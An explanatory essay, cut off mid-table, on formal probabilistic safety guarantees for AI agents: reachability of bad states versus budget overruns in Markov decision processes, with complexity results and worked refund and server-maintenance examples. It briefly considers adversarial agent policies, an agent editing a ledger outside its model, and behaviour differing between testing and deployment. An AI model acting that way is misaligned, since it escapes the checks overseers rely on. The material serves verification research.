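# Two definitions of catastrophe for AI agents: reaching a bad state, or accumulating too much cost

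## Decision processes, costs and the classes of hard problems

A probabilistic safety guarantee puts an upper limit on the probability that a system ends in catastrophe. It requires a definition of catastrophe, and for an agent that acts over many steps, such as a program that issues payments, there are two natural ones. The first marks certain states of the world as forbidden and counts any visit to them as a catastrophe. The second assigns a cost to each step and counts a run as a catastrophe when its total cost exceeds a limit. Both definitions use a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a model with states, actions and known probabilities for the next state given the current state and action.

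### An agent that handles refunds

Take an agent that answers refund requests for an online shop. A shift consists of three requests, one after another, and the model has five states: "request 1", "request 2", "request 3", "shift over" and "paid a stranger". At each request the agent has two actions. If it verifies, it looks up the order and the customer's identity; with probability 0.7 the claim turns out to be valid and the agent pays the full 60 dollars, and with probability 0.3 it pays nothing. If it sends goodwill money, it transfers 20 dollars at once to whatever account the message names. With probability 0.99 that account belongs to the customer. With probability 0.01 it belongs to somebody who has taken over the customer's e-mail, and then the process moves to "paid a stranger" and the run ends. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic short.)

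The "Markov" part is the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions and a function P(s, α, s′), the probability of landing in s′ after taking action α in state s. For every action available in s, these probabilities sum to one. This definition does not include costs. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) attaches a non-negative whole number to each transition and writes K for the accumulated cost, the sum of these numbers over a run. Here, K is the number of dollars the agent pays out during the shift.

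The shop's owner can ask whether the agent will ever pay a stranger, and whether it will pay out more than, say, 100 dollars. If "paid a stranger" is the bad state, the answer to the first question is a reachability probability, the probability that a run ever enters a bad state. If the budget B is 100 dollars, the answer to the second is a tail probability, the probability that K exceeds B. Neither probability determines the other. Three full refunds to honest customers exceed the budget without reaching the bad state, while a single 20-dollar transfer to a thief reaches the bad state but stays within the budget.

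### Checking one policy, or bounding all of them

The model doesn't specify what the agent does, so these probabilities have no values until we choose a policy, which is a rule that picks the agent's next action. Policies are also called "strategies" or "schedulers". Junges and colleagues allow a policy to depend on the whole history of the run and to choose at random among actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state.

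Fixing a policy removes the agent's choices and leaves a Markov chain, in which only chance determines what happens. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the runs in which it happens. If the agent always verifies, the shift goes over 100 dollars exactly when at least two of the three claims are valid, which has probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784. If it always sends goodwill money, it pays at most 60 dollars, but it sends money to a thief's account at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³, about 3%. A third policy verifies until one full refund has gone out and then sends only goodwill money, so it pays at most 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 dollars. This policy needs memory, because the state "request 3" does not record whether a full refund has already gone out.

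| Policy | Pays a stranger | Pays more than $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always verify | 0 | 78.4% |
| Always send goodwill money | 2.97% | 0 |
| Verify until the first full refund, then goodwill money | 1.60% | 0 |
| Worst value over all policies | 2.97% | 78.4% |

Each of the first three rows describes one Markov chain. The last row concerns the MDP as a whole, because it takes the maximum, separately for each question, over every policy the model allows, including randomized policies and policies with memory.

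People already check fixed policies of real AI systems in this way. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that starts from the initial state of a modelled task, queries a language model for an action in every state that its own actions can reach, and adds only the transitions that follow from that action. This produces a Markov chain. The probabilistic model checker Storm, which computes probabilities on such models, then determines exactly whether the chain satisfies a safety property. The method makes the language model deterministic by fixing the random seed, and it works only for environments that somebody has written out as a model. It also covers only memoryless policies, which excludes a refund agent whose next reply depends on the whole conversation. When a policy uses its history, each state of the chain is an entire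 history, and there can be infinitely many of those.

A more basic limit is that the answer holds only for the policy that was checked. If the shop changes the prompt or installs a new version of the model, it has a new Markov chain that the check did not cover.

A cost problem can require that some policy stays on budget or that every policy does. Haase and Kiefer use the example of a research project with a budget. If the investigators have planned everything in advance, the question is whether the plan will stay on budget with probability at least 0.85. If they can still make choices, the question is whether some strategy would. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) compares policies written by language models with the best probabilities any policy can achieve. This best case is a suitable reference for a designer who can choose the policy.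 If the agent's behaviour is unknown, the question is whether *every* policy stays on budget with the required probability. Haase and Kiefer call this the universal cost problem and treat the policy as an adversary that tries to break the budget.

A guarantee for an agent that nobody fully understands needs the universal version, which covers every policy that uses only the actions in the model. Nobody has to find out what the agent's policy is, or whether it behaves in deployment as it did in testing. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent finds a way to do something the model leaves out, such as editing the shop's ledger. The bound can also be very loose. An agent that only ever sends goodwill money will never break the 100-dollar budget, but the worst-case figure for it is still 78.4%. The shop can lower the figure by removing actions. If the payment system refuses a second full refund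 in the same shift, no policy can exceed 100 dollars.

### Running time and the length of the input

These questions can be answered by hand for three requests. Computational complexity theory addresses whether a computer can answer them for a model with millions of transitions. It classifies problems by the time or memory that the best algorithm for them needs, where a "problem" is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions. For example, one problem is to decide, given a Markov chain with costs, a budget and a threshold, whether the tail probability is at most the threshold. The refund shift is one instance of this problem.

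Running time is conventionally measured against the length of the input, which is the number of symbols needed to write the instance down. In the setting of Haase and Kiefer, the input lists the possible next states for each state and action, with their costs and probabilities. For example, verifying at request 1 takes two entries: (request 2, 60, 7/10) and (request 2, 0, 3/10). A model that lists every state and transition in this way is called an explicit model.

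Under this convention, an algorithm can take exponential time even if its number of steps is only proportional to a number in the input, because a number is much larger than its count of digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates this with factoring. Trial division looks for a factor of x by trying the numbers below x one after another, so the count of divisions grows with x itself, and hence exponentially with the number of digits of x. Euclid's method for finding a common divisor, by contrast, takes a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. The difference matters because a binary number with 60 digits is already larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Likewise, a budget of a million dollars takes 20 binary digits to write down, but an algorithm that steps through it dollar by dollar takes a million steps.

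Complexity theorists consider a problem feasible if it can be solved in polynomial time. On an input of length n = 100, an algorithm that needs n³ steps takes a million steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰.

### Six classes, from P to EXPTIME

A complexity class is a set of problems that some kind of algorithm can solve within some limit on resources. Six classes are enough to place the two questions about the refund agent. Each class in this list contains all the classes above it.

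- P: problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Reachability is here. Junges and colleagues give it as a classical result that the largest and smallest reachability probabilities over all policies are computable in polynomial time.
- NP: problems where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Is there a round trip through these cities of total length at most b? Given the trip, anyone can add up the distances.
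- PP: problems for which a coin-flipping algorithm, running in polynomial time, says yes with probability at least one half exactly when yes is correct. The margin can be so thin that no feasible number of repetitions would reveal it. In effect these are counting problems: do at least half of all the possible outcomes have some property?
- The counting hierarchy: a tower of classes with P at the bottom and PP on the next level. Each higher level contains what a PP algorithm could solve if it got free, instant answers to questions from the level below.
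- PSPACE: problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go on an n × n board, with a cap of n² rounds, is one.
- EXPTIME (many papers write EXP): problems that an algorithm can solve in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in n.

PP arises in budget problems because an algorithm can simulate one shift with random numbers, add up the payments and answer yes if the total is within the budget. The probability that it answers yes is exactly the probability that a shift stays within the budget.

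Little has been proved about how these classes differ. The time hierarchy theorem of 1965 implies that P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME, so at least one of the five steps from P up to EXPTIME must lead to a strictly larger class, but nobody has proved which. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ and that PSPACE is strictly larger than NP, largely because nobody has found fast algorithms for the problems in question after decades of searching.

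In late 2026, AI companies announced results on two conjectures related to P ≠ NP. On October 26, OpenAI claimed to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, which holds that even the NP problem 3-SAT (can a formula built from three-part clauses be made true?) requires exponential time. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the claimed algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments exactly in subexponential time, and two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are among the reviewers. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) notes that the review was still going on at that time and that the result would not establish P = NP. Subexponential time can still be far longer than polynomial time. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP. The complexity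 theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that people have regarded as a warm-up to it since the late 1970s. The result points towards P and NP being different but does not prove it, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes. Software has checked Anthropic's proof, but as of late November there was no public record of a full review by independent mathematicians.

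### What "hard" means

Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from X to Y is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast algorithm for Y then gives a fast algorithm for X, because we can translate an instance of X and solve the result. Some results use a looser kind of reduction that may call the algorithm for Y many times, and the same conclusion follows. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. For instance, the round-trip problem above is NP-complete.

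The implications of a hardness result depend on the class. A problem that is hard for EXPTIME provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. If a problem is hard for PP or PSPACE, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP. Nearly everyone would be surprised by this, but nobody has ruled it out. Haase and Kiefer proved that budget questions are hard for PP even in Markov chains without loops, and that the general problem for MDPs is EXPTIME-complete.

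Hardness is also a claim about the worst instances. An algorithm's running time at length n is defined as its time on the slowest input of that length, so *Classifying Problems into Complexity Classes* warns that a hard problem can have any number of easy instances. Suppose the refund agent handles thirty requests. If every payment is 0, 20 or 60 dollars, fewer than a hundred different totals are possible, and a computer can track the probability of each. If the thirty amounts are unrelated and the agent either pays or refuses each one, there can be 2³⁰ totals, more than a billion. Haase and Kiefer mention earlier researchers who reported satisfying experimental results on such budget questions, using a method whose worst case is exponential.

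"Worst case" has two meanings that are easily confused. The worst policy is the most harmful thing an agent could do in a given model, and a guarantee has to cover it if the agent's behaviour is unknown. The worst instance is the model on which the computation takes longest. A shop that wants a guarantee only for its own refund desk needs an algorithm that finishes on its model of that desk, even if the algorithm is slow on other models.

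## Catastrophe as reaching a bad state

Under the first definition of catastrophe, the quantity to compute is the reachability probability x(s), the probability that a run starting in state s reaches a bad state. Junges and colleagues define it as the sum of the probabilities of all finite paths from s that end with their first visit to a bad state. If the agent can return to an earlier state, there are infinitely many such paths, so adding them one by one never finishes, but solving a few linear equations gives the same sum.

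### Linear equations for a fixed policy

Consider an agent that does maintenance work on a company's servers. In the state "Working" it has ordinary permissions. In "Elevated" it has administrator access, and a mistake there can wipe the production database, which is the bad state. The probabilities for one step are invented:

| From | Working | Elevated | Finished | Bad state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
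| Working | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Elevated | 0.90 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The most direct route to catastrophe, from Working to Elevated to the bad state, has probability 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The same route with one extra step in Working has probability 0.00085, and so on without end. To avoid the infinite sum, we look only one step ahead. The probability of catastrophe from a state is the average of the probabilities at the possible next states, weighted by how likely each of them is:

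x(Working) = 0.85 · x(Working) + 0.05 · x(Elevated)

x(Elevated) = 0.90 · x(Working) + 0.02

Finishing adds nothing to the probability of catastrophe, because a finished run can no longer reach the bad state. The first equation simplifies to x(Elevated) = 3 · x(Working). Substituting this into the second gives 2.1 · x(Working) = 0.02, so x(Working) = 1/105, or about 0.95%. The probability from Elevated is 1/35, or about 2.9%.

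The same method works for any Markov chain. Bad states get the value 1, states that cannot reach a bad state get the value 0, and every other state gets an equation of the kind above. The zero states have to be found first because the equations alone don't determine their values. For example, a finished run stays finished, so the equation for Finished would be x(Finished) = x(Finished), which every number satisfies. With that equation included, setting every state to 1 would also solve the system. A search through the graph of possible transitions finds the zero states without any arithmetic on probabilities.

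After that step the solution is unique. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, prove this by supposing that two solutions exist. Their difference d satisfies d = T·d, where T is the matrix of transition probabilities among the undecided states, so d = Tᵏ·d for every k. The entries of Tᵏ are probabilities of still being undecided after k steps. These shrink to zero as k grows, so d is zero. In the maintenance example, the run leaves the two undecided states with probability 0.10 at every step, so the chance that it is still undecided after 100 steps is below 0.003%.

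### Choices and the linear program

The agent could also have a second action in Elevated, asking a human to approve its command. After asking, it returns to Working with probability 0.98, finishes with probability 0.019 and enters the bad state with probability 0.001. If it always asks, the second equation becomes x(Elevated) = 0.98 · x(Working) + 0.001, and x(Working) falls to 1/2020, about 0.05%. Asking makes the bad state 20 times less likely per visit to Elevated but only about 19 times less likely per run, because an agent that asks finishes less often from Elevated, so it goes back to Working and reaches Elevated again slightly more often.

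For a guarantee that covers every policy, x(Elevated) has to be the larger of the two right-hand sides:

x(Elevated) = max { 0.90 · x(Working) + 0.02, 0.98 · x(Working) + 0.001 }

An equation with a maximum is no longer linear. The standard remedy is to require that x(Elevated) be at least as large as each of the two expressions, and to look for the smallest numbers that satisfy this. Such a problem, with a linear quantity to minimise under linear inequalities, is a linear program:

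minimise x(Working) + x(Elevated), where both are at least 0 and

x(Working) ≥ 0.85 · x(Working) + 0.05 · x(Elevated)

x(Elevated) ≥ 0.90 · x(Working) + 0.02

x(Elevated) ≥ 0.98 · x(Working) + 0.001

The program's solution is again 1/105 and 1/35, which the agent attains by never asking. The program works because any numbers that satisfy the inequalities are upper bounds on the true worst-case probabilities. For example, guesses of 1% for Working and 3% for Elevated give right-hand sides of 1%, 2.9% and 1.08%, so all three inequalities hold. The probability of reaching the bad state within zero steps is 0, which is below both guesses. If the probabilities within k steps are no higher than the guesses under every policy, then those within k + 1 steps are no higher than the right-hand sides, and so no higher than the guesses. By induction, this is true for every number of steps. The true worst-case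 probabilities also satisfy the inequalities, so they are the smallest numbers that do, and minimising finds them.

This gives the owner of a system something to check by hand. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses such numbers as certificates, meaning short proofs of a result that a much simpler program can verify. The paper lists four ways a model checker can go wrong: ordinary bugs, algorithms that are unsound without anyone noticing, rounding errors, and faults in third-party software it relies on. The numbers 1% and 3% are a proof of "at most 1% from Working" regardless of which program produced them. Chatterjee and colleagues also wrote a checker and proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

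Linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time even in the worst case. The program has one unknown per undecided state and one inequality for each action available in each state, so it is about as long as the model, and algorithms known since 1979 solve any linear program in time polynomial in its length. That length includes the digits of the probabilities. A transition with probability one in a billion adds only a few more digits than one with probability 0.02, and the running time grows at most polynomially with the number of digits. Trying policies one at a time would be impractical, since a model with only 50 states and two actions in each has 2⁵⁰ memoryless policies.

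### Why memory does not help the worst policy

The program has a single number for each state, although an agent may behave differently in Elevated depending on how it got there. One number is enough to find the highest probability of reaching the bad state, because once the agent is in Elevated, the chance that the run ends in the bad state depends only on what it does from then on. If a policy behaves more dangerously after one history than after another, a policy that behaves in the more dangerous way after both is at least as dangerous. Randomising can't raise the highest probability either, because an average of two probabilities is never above the larger one. Junges and colleagues cite as a classical result that the highest reachability probability over all policies equals the highest over the memoryless policies that make no random choices. Since there are finitely many of those, one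 of them attains the maximum.

To read the worst policy off the solution, one has to pick, among the actions that attain the maximum, those that lead towards a bad state. If the agent could also wait in Elevated for as long as it liked, waiting would add the inequality x(Elevated) ≥ x(Elevated). This always holds with equality, so waiting would appear to be as dangerous as the worst action, even though an agent that waits forever never enters the bad state.

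This result is quite strong for safety. An agent driven by a language model has a long context and may plan ahead or react to anything it reads, but in this model none of that can raise the probability above 0.95%. Budget questions lack this property, as the refund agent's third policy showed.

The method also extends to several kinds of catastrophe. Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026), in *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, consider a robot that may collide, fall or lose communication, and a safety requirement that must hold for every policy. Checking a limit on the severity-weighted sum of the failure probabilities takes one linear program, but some other requirements can't be checked that way. In one example, two actions each lead to failure with probability 1%. The first splits this evenly between two failure states, and the second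 splits it into 0.9% and 0.1%. If the requirement limits the chance that two executions end in the same failure state, the second action is worse (0.0082% against 0.005%). Bao and colleagues handle such cases by solving a series of weighted problems, each of which rules out some of the failure probabilities that were still possible.

### From one run to a deployment

The 0.95% is a probability per run, and companies run agents many times. If each run ends in catastrophe with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one catastrophe in N runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. After 100 runs, this is about 62% for the maintenance agent that never asks and about 5% for the one that always asks.

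Engineering requirements often limit the probability of failure to one in a million. Kwiatkowska and Parker, who work on probabilistic model checking, give the example that an airbag must have a probability of at most 10⁻⁶ of failing to deploy within 0.02 seconds. If an agent has a one in a million chance of catastrophe per run, the probability of at least one catastrophe in a million independent runs is about 63%. To keep that probability at 1%, the chance per run has to be about one in a hundred million.

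If p is the worst-case value from a model that is accurate for every run, the formula is an upper bound even when the runs are not independent, as with an agent that carries memories from run to run. This is because the probability of catastrophe in the next run is at most p whatever happened in the earlier ones. If p is only an average over unknown conditions, such as whether a permission system is broken, the runs can share a cause of failure. In the extreme case, a single defect with probability one in a million causes a catastrophe in either all of a million runs or none. The probability that the deployment has a catastrophe is then only one in a million, though the expected number of catastrophes is still one. Without any assumption about dependence, N · p is an upper bound on the probability of at least one catastrophe. Over a million runs, this bound is a useful 1% if p is one in a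 hundred million, but an uninformative 100% if p is one in a million.

Some agents take one job after another indefinitely, so they have no separate runs to count. In the example, Finished then leads back to Working, and the probability of ever entering the bad state is 1 under every policy, whether or not the agent asks for approval. A guarantee is therefore informative only if it covers a limited period. With a time limit, the most dangerous action may depend on how much time is left, so the memoryless result holds only if the state includes a clock, just as a budget question requires the state to include the running total.

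### Value iteration with bounds on both sides

In practice, model checkers mostly use value iteration instead of solving the linear program. Value iteration starts with 0 for every undecided state and keeps replacing each number with the right-hand side of its equation. After k rounds, the numbers are the highest probabilities of reaching a bad state within k steps, and they rise towards the true values. Model checkers usually stop once a round changes the numbers by less than some small amount.

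This rule can give wrong answers. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) describes a small MDP for which the correct maximum probability is 0.75, but the model checkers PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The probability rose so slowly from round to round that the procedure stopped long before reaching 0.75. This kind of error is dangerous for a safety guarantee because the estimates approach the worst case from below, so stopping early understates the risk.

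Interval iteration fixes this by running a second sequence that starts at 1 and decreases. The true value always lies between the two sequences, and the computation stops when they are close enough. Loops such as waiting forever would hold the upper sequence at 1, so the tools first merge each loop into a single state. On the same MDP, this gave a correct result but took roughly 300,000 rounds.

Quatmann and Katoen's own method gets by without a starting guess for the upper sequence. It splits the probability into the part that reaches a bad state within k steps and the part that does so later. The later part is the probability of still being undecided after k steps, multiplied by some average of the undecided states' own reachability probabilities. The rounds already completed give a bound on those. If a run from state s has probability a of reaching a bad state within k steps and probability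 b of still being undecided then, the ratio a/(1 − b) is what s would score if every undecided run started over from s. The largest such ratio over all undecided states is an upper bound and the smallest a lower bound. For the maintenance agent that never asks, where the true value is 0.952%, the three procedures give these results:

| Rounds | From below only | Interval iteration | Sound value iteration |
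|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59% | 0.59% to 35.5% | 0.90% to 1.92% |
| 50 | 0.947% | 0.947% to 1.46% | 0.952% to 0.962% |

The speed-up from sound value iteration varies a lot with the model. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives an example of a chain on which interval iteration takes 682 rounds to reach a precision of 10⁻⁶ and sound value iteration takes one. Quatmann and Katoen measured an average speed-up of about 20% across their benchmarks. When there are several actions, the bounds need more care, because the worst policy for the first k steps may not be the worst in the long run.

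None of these iterative methods runs in polynomial time. Bao and colleagues note that value iteration can need exponentially many rounds in the worst case, though it often outperforms general-purpose linear programming solvers on the usual benchmarks. Those solvers also normally round their numbers for speed. Giro's *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (2012) combines the two approaches. An approximate method finds a candidate for the worst-case policy, and a linear programming solver starts from that candidate in exact arithmetic. If the candidate is the worst policy, the solver only has to confirm it. Otherwise, the solver continues from there to the exact answer.

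### What the word "polynomial" measures

The polynomial bound is in terms of the number of states, but people usually describe a system by facts about it, such as whether a backup exists, whether the tests have passed, or whether the agent holds a certain key. Fifty yes-or-no facts allow 2⁵⁰ states, about 10¹⁵. A table with one 8-byte number per state would take 9 petabytes, and each further fact would double its size. People in the field call this state explosion.

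Describing a domain by facts instead of listing its states affects the complexity of planning as well as the storage needed. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) shows that even evaluating a given short plan without loops is PP-complete for domains described by facts, whereas it takes polynomial time on a list of states. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* studies choosing a policy to optimize long-run average reward under a similarly compact description. It places the decidable versions of the problem in EXPTIME and in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. So the claim that bad-state problems are easy and budget problems are hard applies to explicit models, and both are hard with a compact description.

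The number of possible states is often smaller than 2⁵⁰ because many combinations can never occur. For example, if the agent gets its key only after the tests pass, a quarter of the combinations are impossible. Someone still has to write a model with few enough states to list.

### When the agent cannot see the state

So far we have assumed that the agent knows which state it is in. A real agent sees log files and messages and has to guess the rest. A model in which the policy can use only such observations is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. They showed the same for models where the aim is to avoid certain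 states, and for approximate versions of these questions.

Their proof adapts an older result about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a string of letters and moves at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. No algorithm can decide in general whether the automaton accepts some string with probability above a given threshold. If we read the letters as actions and acceptance as success, a string is a plan that an agent carries out without observing anything. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), attributes undecidability to the agent having both an infinite or indefinite horizon and only probabilistic information about the state.

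Removing either condition makes the problem decidable. With a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare, though usually far too many to try. The other option is to limit the policy's memory. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) is about whether policies with a small memory can bring the probability of reaching a target as close to 1 as desired. Junges and colleagues point out that finding a policy with a fixed amount of memory is equivalent to finding suitable values for unknown probabilities in a Markov chain. Their results put this problem in ETR, a complexity class between NP and PSPACE. A typical ETR problem is deciding whether a polynomial in several variables has a root.

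A safety guarantee can avoid the undecidability by using an upper bound. Every policy that sees only the observations is also available to an agent that sees the whole state, so the worst case under full observation, which the linear program computes, is an upper bound on the worst case under partial observation. If that bound is low enough, there is no need to solve the partially observed problem. However, the bound can be loose. Suppose the agent may delete one of two databases, and a hidden coin flip has decided which of them is the production database. An agent that sees the result can delete the production database with certainty, while one that doesn't can do so with probability at most one half.

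### When nobody knows the probabilities

The linear program also takes the transition probabilities as given, but for an agent working in a company they must be estimated, for example from logs of earlier runs. Rare transitions make this difficult. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove that samples alone cannot certify that a given policy reaches a target with probability 1 if the number of samples depends only on the size of the model and the desired confidence. In their three-state counterexample, the only way to the target is a transition with a tiny probability ε. Seeing that transition with probability 1 − δ takes at least log δ / log(1 − ε) samples, which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

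For catastrophes, the hidden transition is the one that leads to the bad state. When the maintenance agent asks for approval, that transition has probability 0.001, so a tester who watches 1,000 visits to Elevated has a 37% chance of missing it. The tester needs about 3,000 visits, or about 6,000 runs, for a 95% chance of seeing it. For a transition with probability one in a million, the tester needs about three million visits.

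Akshay and colleagues show that a known lower limit on the nonzero probabilities removes the obstacle. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then one that hasn't occurred in several thousand visits probably cannot occur. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) presents a procedure that doesn't need a known limit. It guesses one half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. Its estimates are reliable once the guess falls below the true limit, but the user cannot tell when that has happened. A lower limit is plausible for a board game with dice but much harder to defend for an agent that reads e-mail from strangers, and I expect most claims of one to be convenient assumptions.

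Sometimes each probability is known only within a range. If the 0.02 chance of a disaster in Elevated could be anything from 0.01 to 0.04, with the chance of finishing adjusted to compensate, then the probability per run lies between 0.48% and 1.9%. Such ranges treat every transition separately. If a single unknown quantity, such as the share of malicious messages, affects many transitions at once, letting each transition take its own worst value can overstate the risk. Accounting for this dependence is computationally hard in general. Junges and colleagues prove that, even for a Markov chain, deciding whether some values of the unknowns raise the reachability probability to a given threshold is ETR-complete, although the problem is in P when the number of unknowns is fixed.

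## Catastrophe as an accumulated cost above a budget

Under the second definition of catastrophe, no single step has to be harmful. The refund agent may make only payments that look reasonable individually but add up to a harmful total. The probability of catastrophe is the tail probability P(K > B), where K is the accumulated cost and B is the budget. K can count dollars, deleted database rows or minutes of downtime. People also use model checkers to answer this kind of question about resources. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes a typical application, computing the probability of reaching a goal before time or energy runs out.

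### The cost of a run and the questions about it

Haase and Kiefer define K as the total cost when a run reaches a designated final state, such as "shift over". They assume that every policy reaches this state with probability 1 and that a run stays there at no further cost. K would be undefined for a run that never finished. Counting only the runs that finish would let a policy look safer by never finishing once its total was too high. Costs are non-negative, so a run that has gone over its budget stays over it.

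The requirement "pay out at most 100 dollars" is a single inequality, K ≤ 100. Haase and Kiefer also allow requirements that combine several inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". For example, if an infusion pump must deliver at least 20 and at most 50 units of a drug, the requirement is "K ≤ 50 and not K ≤ 19". Their *cost problem* is to decide whether some policy meets the requirement with probability at least τ. For a single budget, this means the probability of exceeding it is at most 1 − τ.

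A small change to the model lets us replace any probability threshold with one half. Suppose the shop wants to know whether a shift stays within budget with probability at least 0.85. We can add a first step that puts the run over budget at once with probability 7/17 and otherwise starts the shift as usual. A probability of 0.85 in the original model then becomes 10/17 × 0.85 = 0.5 in the new one. It is therefore enough to study whether the probability of staying within budget is at least one half.

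A quantile query finds the smallest budget B such that K ≤ B with at least a given probability τ. *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2016) uses airport security as an example. Nine out of ten passengers go through a standard check of 20 minutes. The others go through a first stage of 15 minutes and a final one of 10. Between the two stages there is a 20% chance of an extra 5-minute screening, and after each extra screening a 20% chance of another. The average time is about 21 minutes, but the airport can't tell from the average what time it can promise to 99.999% of its passengers. Within 30 minutes, 99.6% get through. (The paper prints 99.996%, which does not fit the probabilities in its text.) The smallest time that suffices for 99.999% is 50 minutes, which allows for five extra screenings.

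Anyone who can check a given budget can also find the smallest sufficient one by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. The search needs a starting range, and Haase and Kiefer prove that under every policy the following budget suffices with probability at least τ, for any τ below 1:

B = k_max · ⌈ |Q| · ( −ln(1 − τ) / p_min^|Q| + 1 ) ⌉

Here k_max is the largest cost of a single step, |Q| is the number of states and p_min is the smallest nonzero probability in the model. The final state can be reached from every state in at most |Q| steps, so an unfinished run has probability at least p_min^|Q| of finishing within the next |Q| steps. Each step costs at most k_max. For the airport, which has three states, the formula gives about 691,000 minutes, more than a year. That is far too large to be a useful estimate, but halving the range up to it 20 times is enough to find the exact answer of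 50. Conversely, if we can compute the smallest sufficient budget, we can check a given budget by comparing the two numbers.

### A fair coin for each cost

Suppose the agent goes through four claims, for 3, 5, 6 and 7 dollars, and a fair coin decides for each whether the agent pays it. This is a Markov chain with five states and no loops. Each of the 16 possible outcomes has probability 1/16, so the probability of staying within budget B is the number of subsets of {3, 5, 6, 7} with a sum of at most B, divided by 16. The 16 sums are

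0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18 and 21.

Eight of them are at most 10, so with a budget of 10 dollars the probability is 8/16. That is at least one half, so the answer is yes. With a budget of 9 dollars, the probability is 7/16 and the answer is no.

One number per state was enough for bad states, but it is not enough for a budget. After the first three claims, the agent may have paid any of eight totals. If the budget is 10 dollars, a total of 0 or 3 is safe whatever happens with the last claim. From a total of 5, 6, 8 or 9, the run stays within budget with probability one half. A total of 11 or 14 is already over budget. The state "three claims done" is the same in all eight cases, so an algorithm needs some other way to tell them apart.

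All the sums differ here, so their number doubles with each added claim. A list of sixty claims fits on one sheet of paper but has about 10¹⁸ subsets. Simulating the process would quickly show that the probability is close to one half, so the hard part is finding out whether it is above or below one half.

### The best policy watches the running total

Once the agent has choices, the running total also affects what it should do. Haase and Kiefer show this with a three-state MDP and a budget of 5. The first step costs 1 or 3, each with probability one half. In the second state, the agent chooses between a sure cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability, and then the run ends.

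| Second action | First cost was 1 | First cost was 3 | Chance of staying within 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure cost of 3 | total 4, within budget | total 6, over budget | 1/2 |
| Gamble between 1 and 6 | total 2 or 7, chance 1/2 | total 4 or 9, chance 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sure cost after 1, gamble after 3 | total 4, within budget | total 4 or 9, chance 1/2 | 3/4 |

A policy that ignores the first cost stays within budget with probability 1/2, and choosing its action at random does not help. The best policy takes the sure cost if the total would stay within budget and gambles otherwise, which succeeds with probability 3/4. Haase and Kiefer remark that this may be surprising, because one would expect a good policy always to prefer small costs. The gamble has a higher expected cost (3.5 against 3), but after a first cost of 3 it is the only action that can keep the total within budget.

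In the same model, the worst policy also depends on the total cost so far. It gambles after a first cost of 1 and takes the sure cost after a first cost of 3, which puts it over budget with probability 3/4. An auditor who tried only policies that depend on the current state would report a worst case of 1/2. Such an audit would be correct if catastrophe meant reaching a bad state, but it understates the risk of exceeding a budget.

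### Results for chains and MDPs, with and without loops

The complexity of the cost problem depends on whether the agent has choices and whether the model has loops. The table gives the results for costs written in binary, with the idea behind each proof.

| Model | Complexity | Why it is this hard | Why it is no harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain without loops | PP-complete, even for a single budget | The tail probability counts subsets | Simulate a run with coin flips |
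| Markov chain with loops | Hard for PP with a single budget, and for PosSLP with several limits; in the counting hierarchy | The number of routes through a chain can equal the output of an arithmetic circuit | Group the runs by how often they use each transition |
| MDP without loops | PSPACE-complete, even for a single budget | The policy plays a game whose aim is an exact sum | Recursion with one level per step |
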